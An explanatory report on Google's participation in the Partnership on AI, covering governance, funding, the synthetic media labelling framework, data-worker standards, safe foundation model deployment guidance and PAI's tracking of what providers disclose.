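# Google's role in the Partnership on AI and other industry ethics bodies

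## How the Partnership on AI was founded and how Google takes part in running it

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a San Francisco nonprofit that brings companies and outside groups together to agree on good practice in artificial intelligence. Google, DeepMind, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016. It has since become a multistakeholder body, meaning one that includes companies, universities, charities and sometimes governments. Its partners include the BBC, UNICEF, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Korea AI Safety Institute.

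PAI is small, with 28 employees in 2024, and mostly produces guidance that partners help write and may then adopt. Google has a seat on its board, helps fund it, and has taken part in projects such as a framework for labelling AI-generated media and guidance on releasing AI models safely. No law requires companies to join PAI or follow its recommendations, so any obligations Google has as a member must come from PAI's own rules or from promises Google makes when it joins a particular project.

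### The launch in 2016

The founders presented PAI on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. According to Conn (2016), they wanted it to study and formulate best practices, improve public understanding of AI and serve as an open platform for discussion. Conn wrote the article, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-chaired PAI with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Conn named Greg Corrado as the leading figure from Google itself.

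*AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) described a planned board of ten, with one representative from each of five companies and the rest from universities and nonprofits. PAI's research would cover fairness, transparency, privacy, reliability and how people and AI systems work together. Parloff suspected that the companies wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI. The founders said that PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies".

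PAI has kept to a version of that promise. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it says it is not a lobbying group but offers itself as a resource to policymakers. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, its timeline of its first ten years, PAI argued against a risk-assessment tool called PATTERN in 2020, held its first policy forum in 2023 and helped draft the code of practice under the EU's AI Act in 2025. These activities may not count as lobbying, but they go beyond providing a discussion forum for researchers.

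When the Partnership on AI launched, Suleyman (2016) wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* of building "new models of open collaboration and accountability" but did not describe any procedure for holding a member company to account.

Apple joined in January 2017, and PAI now usually counts it among the founders. Six directors from outside industry joined the board that same year, which is when PAI says it changed from a company group into a multistakeholder one.

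### Google and DeepMind: two members or one?

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and ran it separately from Google Brain, its in-house AI research group, until 2023. It then merged the two into Google DeepMind, now its main AI laboratory. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

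The earlier separation between DeepMind and Google explains why PAI's records are inconsistent about whether to count them as one participant or two. Suleyman's announcement lists them separately, but the caption under its photograph of the founders identifies Suleyman as "Google/DeepMind" and omits Corrado. Parloff counted one company, Google, whose board member would come from DeepMind. PAI's list of founders has a single entry for "DeepMind and Google", but in its annual report for 2025 PAI thanked DeepMind, Google and Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, as three partners.

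### How PAI governs itself

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out the rules for partners. An organisation applies to become a partner, and the board must approve the application. A company that joins then makes a charitable contribution every year.

PAI's bylaws require its board to have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofit organisations. Directors approve PAI's overall research plan and strategy and oversee its finances, but they do not decide what individual projects conclude. PAI says this is so that it can publish recommendations that do not suit the profit interests of its founding companies.

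PAI also treats its "primary corporate funding" as general support that the giver cannot earmark, so Google cannot use this money to favour one programme over another. The word "primary" leaves some doubt about whether companies also give smaller sums for specific work.

These sensible protections all shield PAI's work from its corporate partners. Once a company has paid its contribution and taken its seat, the rules PAI describes on that page don't require it to adopt recommendations, report on its own conduct or let anyone inspect it. The board isn't set up to carry out inspections either. Its members are unpaid, and PAI reported in its tax return for 2024 that they spend an average of one hour a week on the role.

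### Who has sat for Google

PAI's governance page has Google and DeepMind sharing one board seat "that rotates year over year". The names fit this only roughly.

Suleyman was the first to hold DeepMind's seat on the Partnership on AI (PAI) board. PAI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* announced that Thore Graepel, who led a research group at DeepMind and had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, would take over Suleyman's "DeepMind seat". That phrase suggests that Google had another seat, and an older PAI roster, *Meet the Team*, lists Graepel for DeepMind and Corrado for Google at the same time. The roster dates from when Rebecca Finlay was acting executive director, before PAI made Finlay its chief executive in 2021.

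Seven of the thirteen directors on that roster came from companies and six, including Finlay, came from elsewhere, which would break the rule of equal numbers. If Google and DeepMind count as one company, each side has six. Their two directors therefore most likely shared a seat, and PAI listed both. PAI has not published how the two divided the work or which of them voted, and it is also possible that the board was briefly out of balance.

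By 2024, Google and DeepMind no longer both had directors on PAI's board. PAI's tax return for that year lists only one director from the two organisations, Ben Coppin of DeepMind. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* has a fuller list, with nine directors from companies, including Coppin, and nine from universities, foundations, the BBC and other organisations outside business.

In 2025 Coppin's term ended and Helen King joined the board. The Partnership on AI introduced King as vice-president of responsibility at Google DeepMind, where King had worked for more than ten years and set the strategy for developing and deploying AI responsibly. Coppin and King both came from the DeepMind side, so the yearly rotation is hard to see in the record. The rotation would also mean little since the 2023 merger.

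### What Google pays

Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropic funders 47%, according to its annual report. PAI does not break either figure down by donor. It says "Google/DeepMind" and the other large founders gave it multi-year grants in its early years, but it does not disclose the amounts.

Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, reports revenue of $9,023,889, of which $8,378,072 was contributions and grants. PAI finished 2024 with a surplus of about $650,000, after a deficit of about $1.5 million the year before. The return does not list donors. US charities have to publish this return, known as Form 990, every year, but they may withhold their donors' names from the public copy.

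The return gives some indication of how far PAI depends on large donors. To qualify as a publicly supported charity, PAI adds up five years of gifts and subtracts whatever each donor gave above 2% of its total support. Governments and publicly supported charities are exempt from this cap. For 2020 to 2024, the cap was roughly $700,000 per donor. PAI received $33,346,641 in gifts over those years, of which $14,988,559, or 45%, was above the cap. Large donors must have given more than that, because the figure excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. The figure combines companies with large foundations, so it doesn't show how much Google gave.

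Google's share of PAI's funding is not public, and it is unclear whether Google and DeepMind, as separate partners, pay one contribution or two. This makes the ban on earmarking less reassuring. The ban stops a company from steering its money towards a favoured project, but the company can still decline to renew, and outsiders cannot tell how much losing Google's money would harm PAI.

### Access Now leaves

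The sharpest early criticism of PAI came from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that had joined about a year earlier. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it looked forward to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and warned that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

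Access Now resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020. In its letter to PAI's leadership, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It was leaving partly because it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society groups systematically. The other reason was a disagreement over what PAI should produce. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and outright prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It wrote that members' views differed so radically that PAI's publications could never match its position.

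The second complaint is a weak criticism of PAI itself. PAI was never likely to endorse a ban on facial recognition, because it included both the ACLU, which campaigned for bans, and Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology. Access Now more or less conceded this. The complaint about company behaviour is harder to dismiss, because changing industry practice is a large part of PAI's purpose.

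In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, argued in response that changing industry practice takes a long time, that PAI had run programmes for only two years, and that early results were visible in "incremental choices" by corporate members. Lyons named companies in only one example, Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes. Lyons also pointed to work on fairness and transparency but declined to identify the companies involved. On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact.

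Google does not appear in Access Now's letter or among Lyons's examples, but it does come up elsewhere in the same interview. A week earlier, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and had linked their growth partly to AI. Lyons said that PAI had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies and had formed no steering committee on it. PAI did have a project on sharing the wealth from AI more widely, but after four years it had yet to study a question on which its founders had a good deal to lose. This does not prove that the founders interfered.

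PAI's rules on independence do not really answer Access Now's main objection, which was that companies could attend, listen and carry on as before. PAI undertakes that partners will contribute to its decisions "but never individually dictate" them, and the even split on the board gives nonprofit directors real influence. But Access Now had not accused any company of dictating decisions, and an equal number of seats does not stop companies from ignoring what they hear. VentureBeat also noted that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a given policy paper, so readers could not compare what a company had helped to recommend with what it later did.

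PAI has since taken steps to address this complaint. For its tenth anniversary in 2026, it announced a public tracker, the Global AI Progress Hub, and a yearly report on whether the actions recorded there have real effects. PAI's reasoning was that responsible AI needs evidence that organisations keep their commitments. A working group that includes people from outside the partnership is to guide the report's method. However, the hub "invites" organisations to describe their own actions, so Google can choose whether to take part.

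### The responsibility team moves out of Google DeepMind

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Google planned to make the change in early September. Woo had seen an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

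Staff told managers that they expected to lose independence and to see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to move to research groups. Google's earlier reasoning gives their worry some support. In April 2024, Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2026 move was in the opposite direction, though it may not have involved the same people.

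King leads this team, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article reports that King answered the concerns by saying the work would stay the same and the team would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, and would continue to publish research externally. Google said it made the change because bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. These assurances come from the people responsible for the change and can be checked only against the team's later work.

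It is less certain whether King still represents Google at PAI. In May 2026, PAI's team page still listed Coppin and two other directors whose departures PAI had announced along with King's arrival, so the page was out of date and can't confirm whether King is still on the board. There is no public sign that King has left, and none of the coverage connects the reorganisation with PAI.

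## Labelling AI-generated media: the Partnership's framework and Google's case study

In 2023 Google joined PAI's framework on synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video generated or altered by AI. By joining, it accepted a more specific duty than PAI membership alone requires.

PAI has run a programme on AI and media integrity since 2019, according to its *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information is growing* (2024). Some of the organisations that worked with PAI on media also wanted a technical way to show where a picture or video came from. In 2021 Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a standard for this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes how, under this standard, software attaches a cryptographically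 signed record to a file, listing details such as the AI tool, the author and the editing history. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and some platforms strip it out.

### What the framework asks for

The Partnership on AI (PAI) launched its Synthetic Media Framework in February 2023. The full text, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, addresses builders of AI tools, creators of synthetic media, and its distributors and publishers. An organisation can belong to more than one group. Google is at least a builder and a distributor, since it makes video-generating models and owns YouTube.

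PAI distinguishes two ways of telling people that media is synthetic. Direct disclosure is a sign the audience can see or hear, such as a label or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is a machine-readable signal, such as a C2PA record or an invisible watermark. This signal can travel with the file to another platform, where it may trigger a label.

Builders should make "best efforts" to put indirect disclosure into their tools and outputs, and should publish rules on how people may use them. Creators should say when their work contains synthetic elements, especially if not knowing would change how people perceive it. They should also explain how they got consent from the people shown, with an exception for reasonable artistic or satirical uses. Distributors should disclose synthetic content from third parties when they can detect it confidently. If they know the content is harmful, they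 should respond promptly by labelling it, showing it to fewer people or removing it.

PAI compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws" and says it will not audit or certify anyone. Supporters formally agree to take part in a community of practice and to contribute a case example or analysis every year. The yearly case study is therefore the only firm commitment that produces something outsiders can read.

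In practice, even that duty shrank to one case study per supporter. PAI released ten supporters' cases in March 2024, then five on direct disclosure, and three more in 2025. That made 18 for 18 supporters, although the organisations that signed up at the launch would have owed at least two each by then. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, PAI described the requirement as one case study per signatory.

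### Google joins

The launch supporters included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, but not Google. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023 and Google followed on 14 July, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*. Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president for trust and safety, said in the announcement that Google had recently promised to build watermarking and metadata into its latest generative models. Google had therefore made its main promise on indirect disclosure before it joined, though earlier discussions at PAI may have influenced that promise.

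A week later, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. One commitment was to develop ways, such as watermarking, for people to know when audio or visual content is AI-generated. PAI was already asking much the same of builders.

In February 2024, Google joined the steering committee of C2PA, whose standard attaches a record of origin to a file. Google also has an invisible watermark, SynthID, which is embedded in the content itself. Using both makes sense because signals can be lost when media is posted online. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated images and videos with ten AI tools in September 2026, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and then downloaded what they could. Most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own companies'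 signals.

In the same test, YouTube labelled five of the eight videos, including the one from Google's Gemini, but missed those from Grok, Kling and OpenAI. The researchers list verifiable C2PA records among the signals from Grok and OpenAI, and YouTube says it relies partly on C2PA metadata to detect AI content. Eight videos are too few to estimate a failure rate, but YouTube did not reliably act on the standard even though Google had sat on C2PA's steering committee for more than two years.

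### Google's argument against a simple AI label

PAI published Google's case study in 2025, in the final round. Google had studied how users respond to direct disclosure, and it argued mainly that labels showing only whether content is AI-generated can make people worse at judging what to trust. It still recommended prominent labels where deceptive content carries a high risk of harm, according to PAI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*.

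Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* describes two of Google's concerns. One is the implied authenticity effect: if some content is labelled as AI-generated, people may assume that unlabelled content is real. The other is the liar's dividend, the benefit dishonest people get from the spread of fakes. A politician caught on a genuine recording, for example, can dismiss it as AI-generated. Google considered both when deciding how prominent its labels should be, and concluded that users also need to know where content came from, how old it is and where else it appears.

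PAI's two summaries explain Google's reasoning but give readers little basis for judging the research behind it. They leave out how many people Google studied, what it showed them and how much the labels changed their answers.

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content since March 2024. In a letter to US Senator Mark Warner that year, Google explained that most labels appeared in the expanded description, with a more prominent one on the video itself for sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance. In Search, "About this image" offers background on a picture. Google announced in 2023 that verified election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content that misleadingly depicts real or realistic-looking people or events, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. Most of these rules were in place well before PAI published the case study,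 so the study mainly documented choices Google had already made.

Code for Africa, a civil society organisation whose case study appeared in the same round, argued instead for disclosing all AI-generated or AI-edited content, and for placing the burden on the institutions that make and distribute it rather than on audiences. Its example was an advertisement from May 2024, shortly before South Africa's general election, in which an opposition party showed a computer-generated national flag burning. Voters were outraged and the president called the video treasonous. Partnership on AI thought a label from the party could have kept attention on its message that life would get worse under the ruling party.

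This incident is a weak test of the disagreement. Some people may have objected to the burning flag whether or not it was real, and a single incident can't show what would have happened with a label. The flag also appeared in a political advertisement, the kind of content for which Google favours prominent disclosure, whereas Google and Code for Africa disagree mainly about ordinary, low-risk content.

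### What independent experiments found

Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most direct test of Google's claim. They showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU and asked them whether they believed each one. The posts were split evenly between true and false claims, and between AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image labelled, and a third group saw some labels in the wrong place.

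Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated by AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the groups that saw labels were also more likely to disbelieve true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure where zero means guessing, against 0.47 for the group without labels.

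This supports Google, but the harm was small and depends on the mix of posts. AI images with true claims made up a quarter of the experiment. Labels would do more good than they did here if most AI images in someone's feed were deceptive, and more damage if most were harmless illustrations. Better detection would not fix the whole problem, because a genuine photograph with a false caption should not get an AI label.

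The evidence for the implied authenticity effect is weaker. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany a mix of real news photographs and AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in unlabelled images by only 0.057. Among unlabelled images, the increase was statistically significant only for authentic photographs. The researchers caution that the study was too small to settle that point, and that even a slight effect could matter on a platform with many unlabelled fakes.

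Research on text gives some further support to Google's preference for context. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults considered an article less accurate when it had an AI label. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants told true from false better with an indicator they used as a guide to the evidence behind a text than with a plain AI label or no label. Neither experiment tested the tools Google uses.

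Google also has a commercial reason to prefer discreet labels. It sells AI tools and earns money from ads beside videos, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content labelled as AI. Google's conclusion may still be right, but its commercial interest is a good reason to want the underlying data.

### A fake candidate and a holiday photo

Suppose someone makes a realistic video of a candidate conceding an election before voting has finished. Under PAI's framework, the company behind the AI tool should have tried to embed an indirect signal, and the creator should disclose that the video is synthetic. Even if neither does, a platform that confidently detects that the video is synthetic should disclose it. PAI lists deceiving voters among the harms it wants to prevent, so the platform should also consider limiting or removing the video.

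Google's rules have much the same result. If the creator used one of Google's tools, the video should contain SynthID. YouTube requires the creator to disclose the altered or synthetic content, and *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* warns that YouTube may add a label the creator cannot remove. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose risk losing videos or their share of advertising revenue. According to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, YouTube also began automatically labelling videos with significant AI use in May 2026, placing the label above the description on long videos and over the picture on Shorts.

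If a campaign ran the video as an advertisement, it would have to tick a box declaring the synthetic content. Under Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), Google then adds the disclosure itself in some formats, including Shorts on mobile phones, and leaves it to the advertiser in others.

A family might use AI to brighten the sky in a holiday photo and remove a stranger from the background. PAI's definition of synthetic media covers this photo because it includes realistic images that someone has modified. Few viewers would see the photo differently if they knew about the edits, but the framework does not specify how small an edit must be before disclosure becomes unnecessary.

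Google would require little or no disclosure. If the photo appeared in a YouTube video, the creator would probably not need to disclose the edit, because the rule covers only content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* also exempts the use of AI for production assistance. If the family used a Google tool, Google says anyone curious could still ask Gemini or Search to check for SynthID.

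Meta had no such threshold when it began putting a "Made with AI" label on synthetic content in May 2024. The label also appeared on images with minor AI edits, which surprised their creators. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. This is better evidence against labelling everything in the same way than anything in PAI's summaries of Google's research.

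### What PAI adopted

PAI drew on all 18 cases for its June 2025 recommendations. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) called for "contextual disclosures (not just binary labels)", with prominent labels for high-risk content and subtler signs for the rest. Both points closely match Google's position. The paper also linked to Google's case study and used the three-dot menu from that study as an example of a signal platforms could standardise.

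Google was not necessarily the reason, since Meta's experience supported the same conclusion and the EU has been moving in a similar direction. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a draft EU code of practice proposed a visible icon with a second layer explaining what had been manipulated.

Some of the recommendations would require more of Google than its case study did. Leibowicz and Cardona wanted all content, including authentic material, to carry information about its origin, which is closer to Code for Africa's position. They asked the industry to agree on which edits are significant enough to disclose, the question raised by the holiday photo. They also told organisations to publish regular compliance reports and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. PAI has not made these recommendations conditions of supporting the framework.

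### Advertising labels and the law

Google extended disclosure to advertising in general in July 2026. In *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, Sharma (2026) announced a "How this ad was made" panel for advertisements on Search, YouTube and Discover. Users open it through a menu or an information icon. Google fills in the disclosure automatically when an advertiser uses its AI tools, and it lets other advertisers declare their use of AI.

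AI-generated advertisements carry a label on the ad itself only in the EU, India and New York, according to *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*, an article by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which notes that Google's policy follows local disclosure rules. The same AI-made picture of a hotel could therefore have a visible label in Paris and only a panel entry in Chicago. PPC Land's *Google shifts AI ad labeling liability entirely to advertisers* emphasises that advertisers remain responsible for declaring AI material they made elsewhere.

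The timing also suggests that legislation mattered. The EU's AI Act began to require machine-readable marking of AI output and visible disclosure of deepfakes on 2 August 2026, less than a month after the announcement. By then Google had supported PAI's framework for three years, and in that time had introduced disclosure rules for election advertisements and realistic YouTube videos. The framework may have encouraged those steps, but there is no clear evidence that Google would have acted differently without it. Google offered a visible label for ordinary commercial advertisements only where the law required one. The worldwide panel goes further, and fits PAI's advice on subtle signals for low-risk content.

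PAI's clearest achievement was getting companies to explain their decisions publicly in a shared vocabulary. It did not establish whether the companies' labels worked. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried to do that in August 2026, using EU law as their standard. In a sample of 500 posts from the four platforms, the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified. The researchers had to collect the posts themselves because the EU's public database of moderation decisions cannot be searched for labelling.

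## Safe deployment and data work: guidance that Google helped write or adopted

In the clearest documented case of PAI's advice changing practice at Google, DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data enrichment in 2022. Data enrichment is the paid human work of labelling data, cleaning it and reviewing what a model produces. The workers often live on a different continent from the company that uses the data, and many work in poor conditions.

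### DeepMind's rules for data workers

PAI published its recommendations in 2021, and DeepMind was the first company to work with it on putting them into practice. Jindal (2022) explains why DeepMind wanted help in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*. DeepMind already had an externally chaired ethics committee for studies of human participants, but the committee's rules assume that people can leave a study freely and that their pay does not depend on completing a task. These rules did not fit data workers, who are paid for completing tasks.

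DeepMind committed to paying data workers at least their local living wage and gave its researchers a spreadsheet of the rates. It decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers receive cash, not gift cards or vouchers. It also banned unexplained mass rejections, in which a client refuses a large batch of finished tasks. A mass rejection can cost workers their wages and lower their ratings on the platform where they find work. DeepMind now had to pay workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud.

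A new checklist listed what researchers should put in their instructions to workers. Researchers also had to run a small pilot before each project, which could show whether the instructions were clear and how long the tasks took. Staff from five DeepMind teams, including legal, security and ethics research, then reviewed each plan. Researchers with a strong reason could ask for exceptions, but never to the requirements to pay a living wage and give workers a way to contact them.

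Some of this was hard to carry out. Where a platform disclosed only a worker's country, researchers could use a national average, but that may be less than a living wage in an expensive city. Platforms also made it hard to message workers or rehire them.

Two research teams tried the process before DeepMind introduced it everywhere. Early users said it was efficient and made them think about the workers' experience. DeepMind's managers also expected it to save researchers time and produce better data, so PAI was not asking the company to act against its own interests.

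The case study contains no comparable evidence from workers. Jindal acknowledged that the effect on them was hard to assess so soon and wrote that PAI "is not positioned to audit AI practitioners". DeepMind's own staff reviewed the projects, and PAI had helped design the system it was describing. The study is therefore good evidence of what DeepMind changed, but not of how consistently it followed the new rules. It also predates DeepMind's merger with Google Brain and doesn't cover the rest of Google.

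PAI published versions of DeepMind's documents for other organisations to use, as it announced in *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly*. There has been little follow-up evidence. PAI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that model providers had not published research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

### How the deployment guidance works

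Paying data workers a living wage is also one of the minimum practices in PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can use to build many applications. PAI released the guidance for public comment on 24 October 2023, about a week before the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

A company that provides a foundation model starts by choosing one of three capability levels on the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The lowest level covers models for a narrow task, such as generating music. The middle level covers general chatbots and tools that generate realistic images or voices. The highest covers frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable existing models. If a model could fit two levels, the company should choose the higher one.

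It then chooses how to release the model. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that others can download and run it. It can keep the weights private and offer access through an app or a programming interface. It can also choose a research release or private development. The website displays the guidelines that match both answers. Each guideline includes minimum practices, and many also include more ambitious ones.

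All 22 guidelines apply to frontier models offered through a restricted interface. PAI advises companies not to publish a frontier model's weights until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

Partnership on AI (PAI) defines frontier models loosely. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) includes a checklist under which a model could qualify if it meets "at least some" of four criteria: a significant advance in capability, a breakthrough in scale, unusual ability to teach itself, or the power to act directly in the world. Many ordinary AI products can now take actions such as running commands, so the last criterion no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest. Each company classifies its own models, and PAI has no procedure for challenging the classification.

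The duties for frontier models begin before development. The provider should forecast what the model will be able to do, start with smaller versions and publish a "pre-systems card" describing its plans for data, testing and risk management. Before release it should test the model internally, give outside researchers enough access and time to evaluate it, and commission independent experts to try to make it misbehave. It should publish the results. After release it should monitor use, report serious incidents to regulators and have criteria for withdrawing the model.

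In November 2024 PAI turned parts of the guidance into three checklists. One covers frontier models behind a restricted interface, and another covers frontier models that a company uses internally or builds into its own products. The third, for general-purpose models with open weights, lists 15 measures and divides the work among the company that trained the model, those who adapt it, the sites that host it and the developers who build applications. The company that trained the model has a leading role in 12 of the 15 measures. PAI often words these measures more softly than the frontier practices, with phrases such as "providers can" or "could".

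### Google helped, but did not endorse the text

The working group behind the guidance included Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Reena Jana of Google, along with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and several research institutes. PAI states that the text does not represent the views of these individuals or their organisations. Taking part therefore did not commit Google to anything, whereas joining the synthetic media framework required a case study.

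Partnership on AI (2023) included eight statements of support in its launch announcement, from people at Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel, the BBC, the ACLU and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and from the chair of PAI's board. None came from Google. This may not mean much, because six of the eight supporters were current or former members of PAI's board, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which also had people in the working group, did not supply statements either. The statements mostly praised PAI's process, and no company promised to follow the guidelines.

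### Gemini and Gemma compared

Google releases models in two ways that Partnership on AI (PAI) treats very differently. It offers Gemini through its own apps and interfaces, and it publishes the weights of a smaller family of models called Gemma. Under PAI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a new top-end Gemini model would most likely count as a frontier model with restricted access. Gemma 2, from 2024, is one of the examples in the guidance's open-weights checklist.

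| Task | Gemini, through an interface | Gemma, with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Give external researchers access before release | Consider the same, and test whether users could retrain the model to remove its safeguards |
| Preventing misuse | Filter content, limit access and enforce terms of use | Build in safeguards that are hard to remove, and give developers safety tools |
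| Monitoring | Watch how people use the model | Follow public forums and user reports, because people can run copies privately |
| Marking AI content | Provide visible labels and machine-readable signals | Embed signals where possible, though users may be able to avoid them |
| Withdrawal | Restrict, suspend or retire the model | End support or change the licence, but accept that copies will remain |

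For Gemma 2, Google published a technical report and a model card (a short document on a model's design, intended uses, test results and limits). The model's licence prohibited harmful uses, and Google soon added ShieldGemma, a set of models that developers can use to filter harmful text. These steps are close to what PAI suggests for an open model. The licence offers only modest protection, though, because Google can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

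Google has much more control over Gemini than over Gemma, and tells the public less about it. PAI asks providers to publish a "key ingredient list", which can include a model's size, architecture, computing power and approach to training data. Google published Gemma 2's size and the amount of text used to train it, but has not given the equivalent figures for its main Gemini models. PAI allows companies to withhold details if publishing them would create enough risk of harm, but makes no exception for commercial secrecy.

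### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and opened it to all users of the Gemini app within days, but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. A fuller technical report came later still. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, also criticised the delay in a summary republished by Writing Partners.

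Google had said in April that the March version was experimental and that it would release full documentation when the model became generally available. In response to the lawmakers, it said that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

PAI's guidance partly supports the first argument, because it encourages companies to try out a frontier model before full deployment. But it describes these trials as "limited, experimental environments", and an app open to the general public hardly fits that description. The second argument does not answer the complaint about disclosure. Outside testing may well have made the model safer, but users and independent researchers could not judge the results until Google published them.

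Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. At launch it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework, its own policy for dangerous capabilities. The criticism may have contributed to this, but the lawmakers and researchers who made it relied on a promise Google had made to governments. They had no comparable promise to cite in PAI's guidance.

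### PAI checks what providers disclose

PAI came closer to checking on companies in its 2025 progress report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. Pratt and Tanjaya examined what 12 providers, including Google, disclosed about their models' effects after release. They divided the subject into 18 activities, such as reporting how people use a model or sharing summaries of incidents, and rated how widely providers had adopted 17 of them by November 2024.

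Only two activities were common to more than half the providers: letting users give feedback and committing resources to research on social effects. Eleven activities had low or no adoption. No provider systematically reported AI incidents to a third party. Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback that could help train their models.

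Google's record was mixed. It used automated systems to detect abuse of its models on its cloud service, explained how it handled feedback on Gemini and supported independent research on AI's economic effects. But it was one of four providers that explicitly said they did not share usage data externally. Google had also not disclosed any figures on computing power, energy or carbon emissions, while five other providers had disclosed at least some. PAI did not count SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, as adoption of its watermarking practice, presumably because that practice also involves tracking marked content.

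This is a limited form of oversight. PAI relied on public information, asked companies to confirm the facts, and did not judge how well they carried out each practice. Jana, from Google, was again in the working group, although PAI kept control of the text. The main ratings describe the whole field, so readers have to search the annex or a linked spreadsheet to learn what Google did.

PAI published a second progress report in April 2026. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists Google among the 13 providers covered. PAI found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information, while the others often lagged. The public still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were. PAI's summary does not name the leaders, so it doesn't show whether Google had changed its position on usage data.

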